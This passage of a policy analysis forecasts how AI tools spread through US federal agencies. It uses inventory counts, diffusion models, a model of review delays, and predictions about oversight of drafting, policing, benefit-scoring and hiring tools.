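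Even 69 percent is too high, because it includes NASA's newly listed research projects. Listing them raised the agency's entries from 18 to 425, though NASA told FedScoop that its use of AI had changed little. Without NASA, the rise is 51 percent. The agency's numbers had varied widely before. According to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports*, GAO counted 390 NASA uses for fiscal 2022, while the government's consolidated 2023 list had only 33.

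The 2023 total is the least reliable of the three. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (Werner, 2024) gives 710, and MeriTalk gives 757. For fiscal 2022, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found about 1,200 uses at 20 agencies, 15 of which had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Comparing that figure with the 2023 totals would imply that federal AI use fell by about two fifths just as ChatGPT arrived, which is hardly credible. Part of the gap arises because agencies had kept 353 of the uses GAO counted off their public lists, according to Federal News Network.

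The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. According to Brookings, it also does not account for AI that DOGE deployed. Some agencies have not taken part. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration first published a list in March 2026, years after the law required one.

The total also includes tools that nobody is using. About 9 percent of the 2025 entries are retired, and among entries that listed a stage, nearly 60 percent were still in the pilot stage or earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted, about half the total. Agencies can also certify common office uses in bulk, so a chatbot for 50,000 people may add nothing to the total.

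*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (GAO, 2025) has the most useful count of generative AI. Auditors reviewed the AI inventories of 11 agencies and confirmed with nearly all of them which uses involved generative AI. These uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI went from 6 percent of all uses to 25 percent, and other AI uses grew by 54 percent.

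Seven of the 11 agencies reported some generative AI in 2023 and ten did in 2024, so by that measure the technology had nearly finished spreading. But agencies were still planning, buying or developing 159 of the 282 uses. A forecast has to specify whether it covers agencies, uses or employees, because each can be at a different stage of adoption.

### Fitting a curve to three totals

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. A few users adopt early, growth speeds up as others hear about the technology, and it slows when few non-users remain. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass expressed this as an equation:

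dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the technology, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows. The remaining 1 − F adopt at the rate p + qF. The term p covers reasons unconnected with earlier adopters, such as a supplier's discount or an order to adopt, and qF grows as more agencies adopt. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.6, about 3 percent of the remaining agencies adopt in a year when nobody has the tool, and 33 percent do when half have it. A high q doesn't prove that agencies influence one another, since a steadily falling price and differing budgets would produce much the same curve.

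With p at zero, the equation gives the logistic curve, which is easier to fit:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N is the total in year t, K the ceiling, r the speed and m the midpoint. For three totals a year apart, the ceiling follows directly:

K = N₂(N₁N₂ + N₂N₃ − 2N₁N₃) / (N₂² − N₁N₃)

Fitting the curve to counts of 710, 2,133 and 3,611 gives a ceiling of about 4,390 and a midpoint just after the 2024 count. On this curve, federal agencies have already done more than four fifths of the adopting they will ever do. The table shows how easily that conclusion changes.

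| Method | Ceiling | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve through the three totals | 4,390 | 4,210 |
| Logistic curve, leaving NASA out of every year | 3,520 | 3,460 |
| Logistic curve, using the December count of 1,757 for 2024 | 8,280 | 5,710 |
| Gompertz curve, an S-curve that levels off more slowly | 5,850 | 4,650 |
| Straight line | None | 5,050 |

Four late agencies are enough to nearly halve the estimated ceiling, from 8,280 to 4,390. The logistic and Gompertz curves each have three unknowns, so their exact fit to the three totals is not evidence for either. The straight line has only two unknowns and still comes within 20 uses of every total. There is also no reason to expect a ceiling near 4,400, because even though the number of agencies is limited, each can always list another use.

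Bass predicted that American sales of colour televisions would peak in 1968, and they did level off at about that time. But in 1997 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that when a model is fitted to adoption data, its estimate of the ceiling tends to be close to the last number observed, at whatever stage the estimate is made. Bass, Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller had conceded in 1990 that by the time there is enough data to estimate the curve reliably, it is too late for the forecast to be much use. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how an AI tool would spread between governments and then checked its accuracy.

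The inventory supports only a modest forecast, about an 80 percent chance that the 2026 total will exceed 3,611. Most of the remaining 20 percent is the chance that a change in definitions will lower the count. In 2024, a clearer definition of research was enough to lower the totals of both NASA and the Energy Department.

### Adding the delay before review

Adding a delay between adopting a tool and reviewing it makes the Bass equation more useful for oversight. Suppose 100 agencies could adopt a tool, p is 0.03, q is 0.6, and every agency gets an independent review exactly two years after it adopts. Working in yearly steps, the share of adopters not yet reviewed in year t is 1 − F(t − 2)/F(t).

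| Year | Agencies with the tool | Reviewed | Not yet reviewed | Share not yet reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| 6 | 54 | 25 | 29 | 54% |
| 7 | 70 | 38 | 32 | 46% |
| 8 | 84 | 54 | 30 | 35% |
| 10 | 97 | 84 | 13 | 13% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p, q or the delay for any government AI tool. The value of q is fairly high. A 1990 review of 213 published fits, mostly of consumer products, found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q.

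Two of the model's results should be more reliable than its exact numbers. The share of unreviewed agencies falls from year 3 onwards, but their number keeps rising until year 7, so an official who reports only the percentage can show steady progress while more agencies run unreviewed tools every year. The delay matters far more than the strength of imitation. Lowering q to 0.38 changes the shares for years 3 and 6 only slightly, to 76 and 49 percent, whereas cutting the delay to one year lowers them to 48 and 30 percent.

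The model's most optimistic assumption is that the delay is constant. OMB gave agencies roughly two years to apply its safeguards, and many missed the final deadline. DWP's fraud model went longer than that without public scrutiny, and some tools will never get any.

To measure the delay, researchers would need to know when each tool came into use and when someone finished reviewing it. Agencies report the first date on OMB's form. Instead of the second, they report only whether an independent review has taken place, and only for high-impact uses in full operation. Adding the review's completion date to the form would let researchers replace the two-year guess with a measurement. To estimate p and q, they would need the date each agency started using the same product, which GSA could probably supply from its records of chatbot orders.

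### Five kinds of tool

This section forecasts five kinds of tool separately because they spread through different channels. Separate forecasts are also easier to defend and check than a single curve for "government AI". The probabilities below are judgements, not outputs of a model, and every prediction runs to 31 December 2027.

| Tool | Prediction | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
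| Office drafting | OMB still lets agencies report AI first drafts in bulk | 90% | Instructions that require separate entries or numbers of users |
| Rule and bill drafting | No US federal court has struck down or sent back a rule because of how the agency used AI to write it or answer comments | 85% | One such ruling |
| Police reports | At least four US states require reports to disclose the use of AI | 70% | Three states or fewer |
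| Benefit and fraud scoring | A federal auditor has published at least one new finding of a scoring tool that an agency left off its inventory or wrongly labelled | 85% | No such finding in any audit from December 2026 onwards |
| Hiring | Under a quarter of federal AI uses that evaluate applicants carry the high-impact label in OMB's latest consolidated inventory | 75% | A quarter or more, among at least ten such uses |

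Office drafting tools will keep spreading through shared contracts and through staff who already use them at home. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) found that suppliers sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had set no requirement for it. The spread is nearly complete among the largest federal agencies. Eric Ueland of OMB said in spring 2026 that more than three quarters of them had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees the year before, and several of the largest agencies don't employ 10,000 people. Most of the remaining growth will be in small agencies and local government, probably within two or three years at current prices.

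Oversight of AI-assisted office drafting will probably stay limited. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that, under National Archives guidance, AI that an employee uses for "personal convenience" falls outside the rules on keeping records. An auditor who later wants to sample drafts may find that none survive. OMB also has little reason to end bulk reporting.

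Political leaders are driving the use of AI in rule drafting. Ueland has suggested using it to check executive orders, OMB memos and other policy documents for consistency with the President's intentions, and having it write them would be a small further step. The effect will appear later in published rules than in guidance documents. The prediction about courts depends mainly on timing, because an agency has to finish a rule, someone has to sue, and a judge has to decide, all within 13 months. The judge would also be working from a public record that may contain no trace of the AI. One lawsuit over AI and public comments has already begun, but that doesn't raise the probability. A ruling against an agency would suggest that courts can detect more AI use than the record seems to show. Legislators' use of AI to write bills will probably spread faster, but few have to disclose it, so a prediction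 about bills would be almost impossible to check.

Police departments will mostly get report-writing software from the company that already supplies their cameras. It will spread one department at a time, and more slowly where prosecutors object. Oversight should be better than for other drafting tools because defence lawyers have a reason to challenge reports on a client's behalf and a judge to hear the challenge. Utah and California both had disclosure laws by the end of 2025, and all 50 state legislatures normally meet in 2027, so two more laws look likely. If four states do require disclosure, there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that at most two of them will also require departments to keep the first AI draft, because a notice adds only a sentence to a report, while saved drafts give the defence something to use.

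Benefit and fraud scoring should spread most slowly, because each agency needs a model trained on its own claimants. The Social Security Administration listed 5 AI uses of all kinds for fiscal 2022, 23 for 2024 and about 33 for 2025. Of the 2025 uses, 17 support benefits or other services. Scoring tools will most likely spread through orders and funding from above, and the orders need not mention AI. After the President's orders against diversity programmes, one agency in the health department reported tools that look for job descriptions and grants that violate those orders.

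On paper these tools get the closest oversight, but auditors keep finding gaps in it. In 2026 they found omissions at the Small Business Administration and the tax service. A lack of new findings by the end of 2027 would be a good sign only if auditors had kept looking, so anyone scoring this prediction should also count the audits.

AI for hiring could spread fastest of the decision tools because agencies share the same recruitment systems. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM plans to keep adding features to the systems that agencies use to advertise jobs and assess applicants, and it told agencies not to wait for them. In 2024 OPM reported only two AI uses of its own and flagged both as affecting rights or safety. Its August 2026 memo suggested that most uses in hiring are not high-impact, and few personnel offices will volunteer for testing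 that OPM has called unnecessary. The memo also reminds agencies that they can still use AI labeled high-impact, so some may keep the label out of caution. If a quarter or more do, advice from central agencies has less influence on classification than the forecast assumes.

If the five predictions were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that all of them come true and a one in 20 chance that three or more fail. Three failures would therefore be a good reason to reject the reasoning behind the predictions, unless one event had caused all three.

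### Events that could upset the forecasts

An order against one supplier, such as the removal of Anthropic's products, can make a forecast about a single product wrong within hours. It has less effect on a forecast about a type of tool, because most offices switch to another chatbot.

A scandal would matter more for benefit scoring and police reports than for office drafting, because both leave identifiable victims. If the chance of a major scandal is 10 percent a year, it is 19 percent over two years, which is high enough to include in a forecast but too low to assume. Lawsuits tend to arrive late but take effect quickly. Michigan settled seven years after it stopped making automatic fraud findings, and Arizona prosecutors were advising police within two weeks of a judge's decision.

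Budget cuts can reduce AI use or increase it. An agency short of money may drop a chatbot when its discount ends. Federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so the agency often won't have had a chance to plan for the full price. But an agency short of staff has more reason to use AI and fewer people to review it. In the model above, lengthening the delay from two years to three raises the unreviewed share in year 6 from 54 to 73 percent, even if no additional agencies adopt. Cuts can also distort the count of AI uses. The Agency for International Development reported 137 uses in 2024, and the administration closed it the next year. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed the inventory by eight weeks.

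The largest uncertainty is more capable agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The US health department planned a pilot for employees who need more than a chatbot, to learn how they use such tools and what a wider launch would require (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*). South Korea's science ministry has a team developing agents for administrative work. Will reports that at an innovation summit in October 2026, Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health described moving within a year from personal productivity to purpose-built applications. The Library of Congress now gets more proposals for AI experiments than it can support.

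AI agents would blur the five categories. An agent that opens a claimant's file, scores the risk of fraud, drafts the refusal and sends it is both a decision tool and a drafting tool. The forecasts for drafting tools all assume that somebody reads the draft, but an agent could send the letter without any employee reading it. The inventory might not show this change, because the 2025 form no longer includes a question about whether a high-impact tool can act without human intervention, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*.
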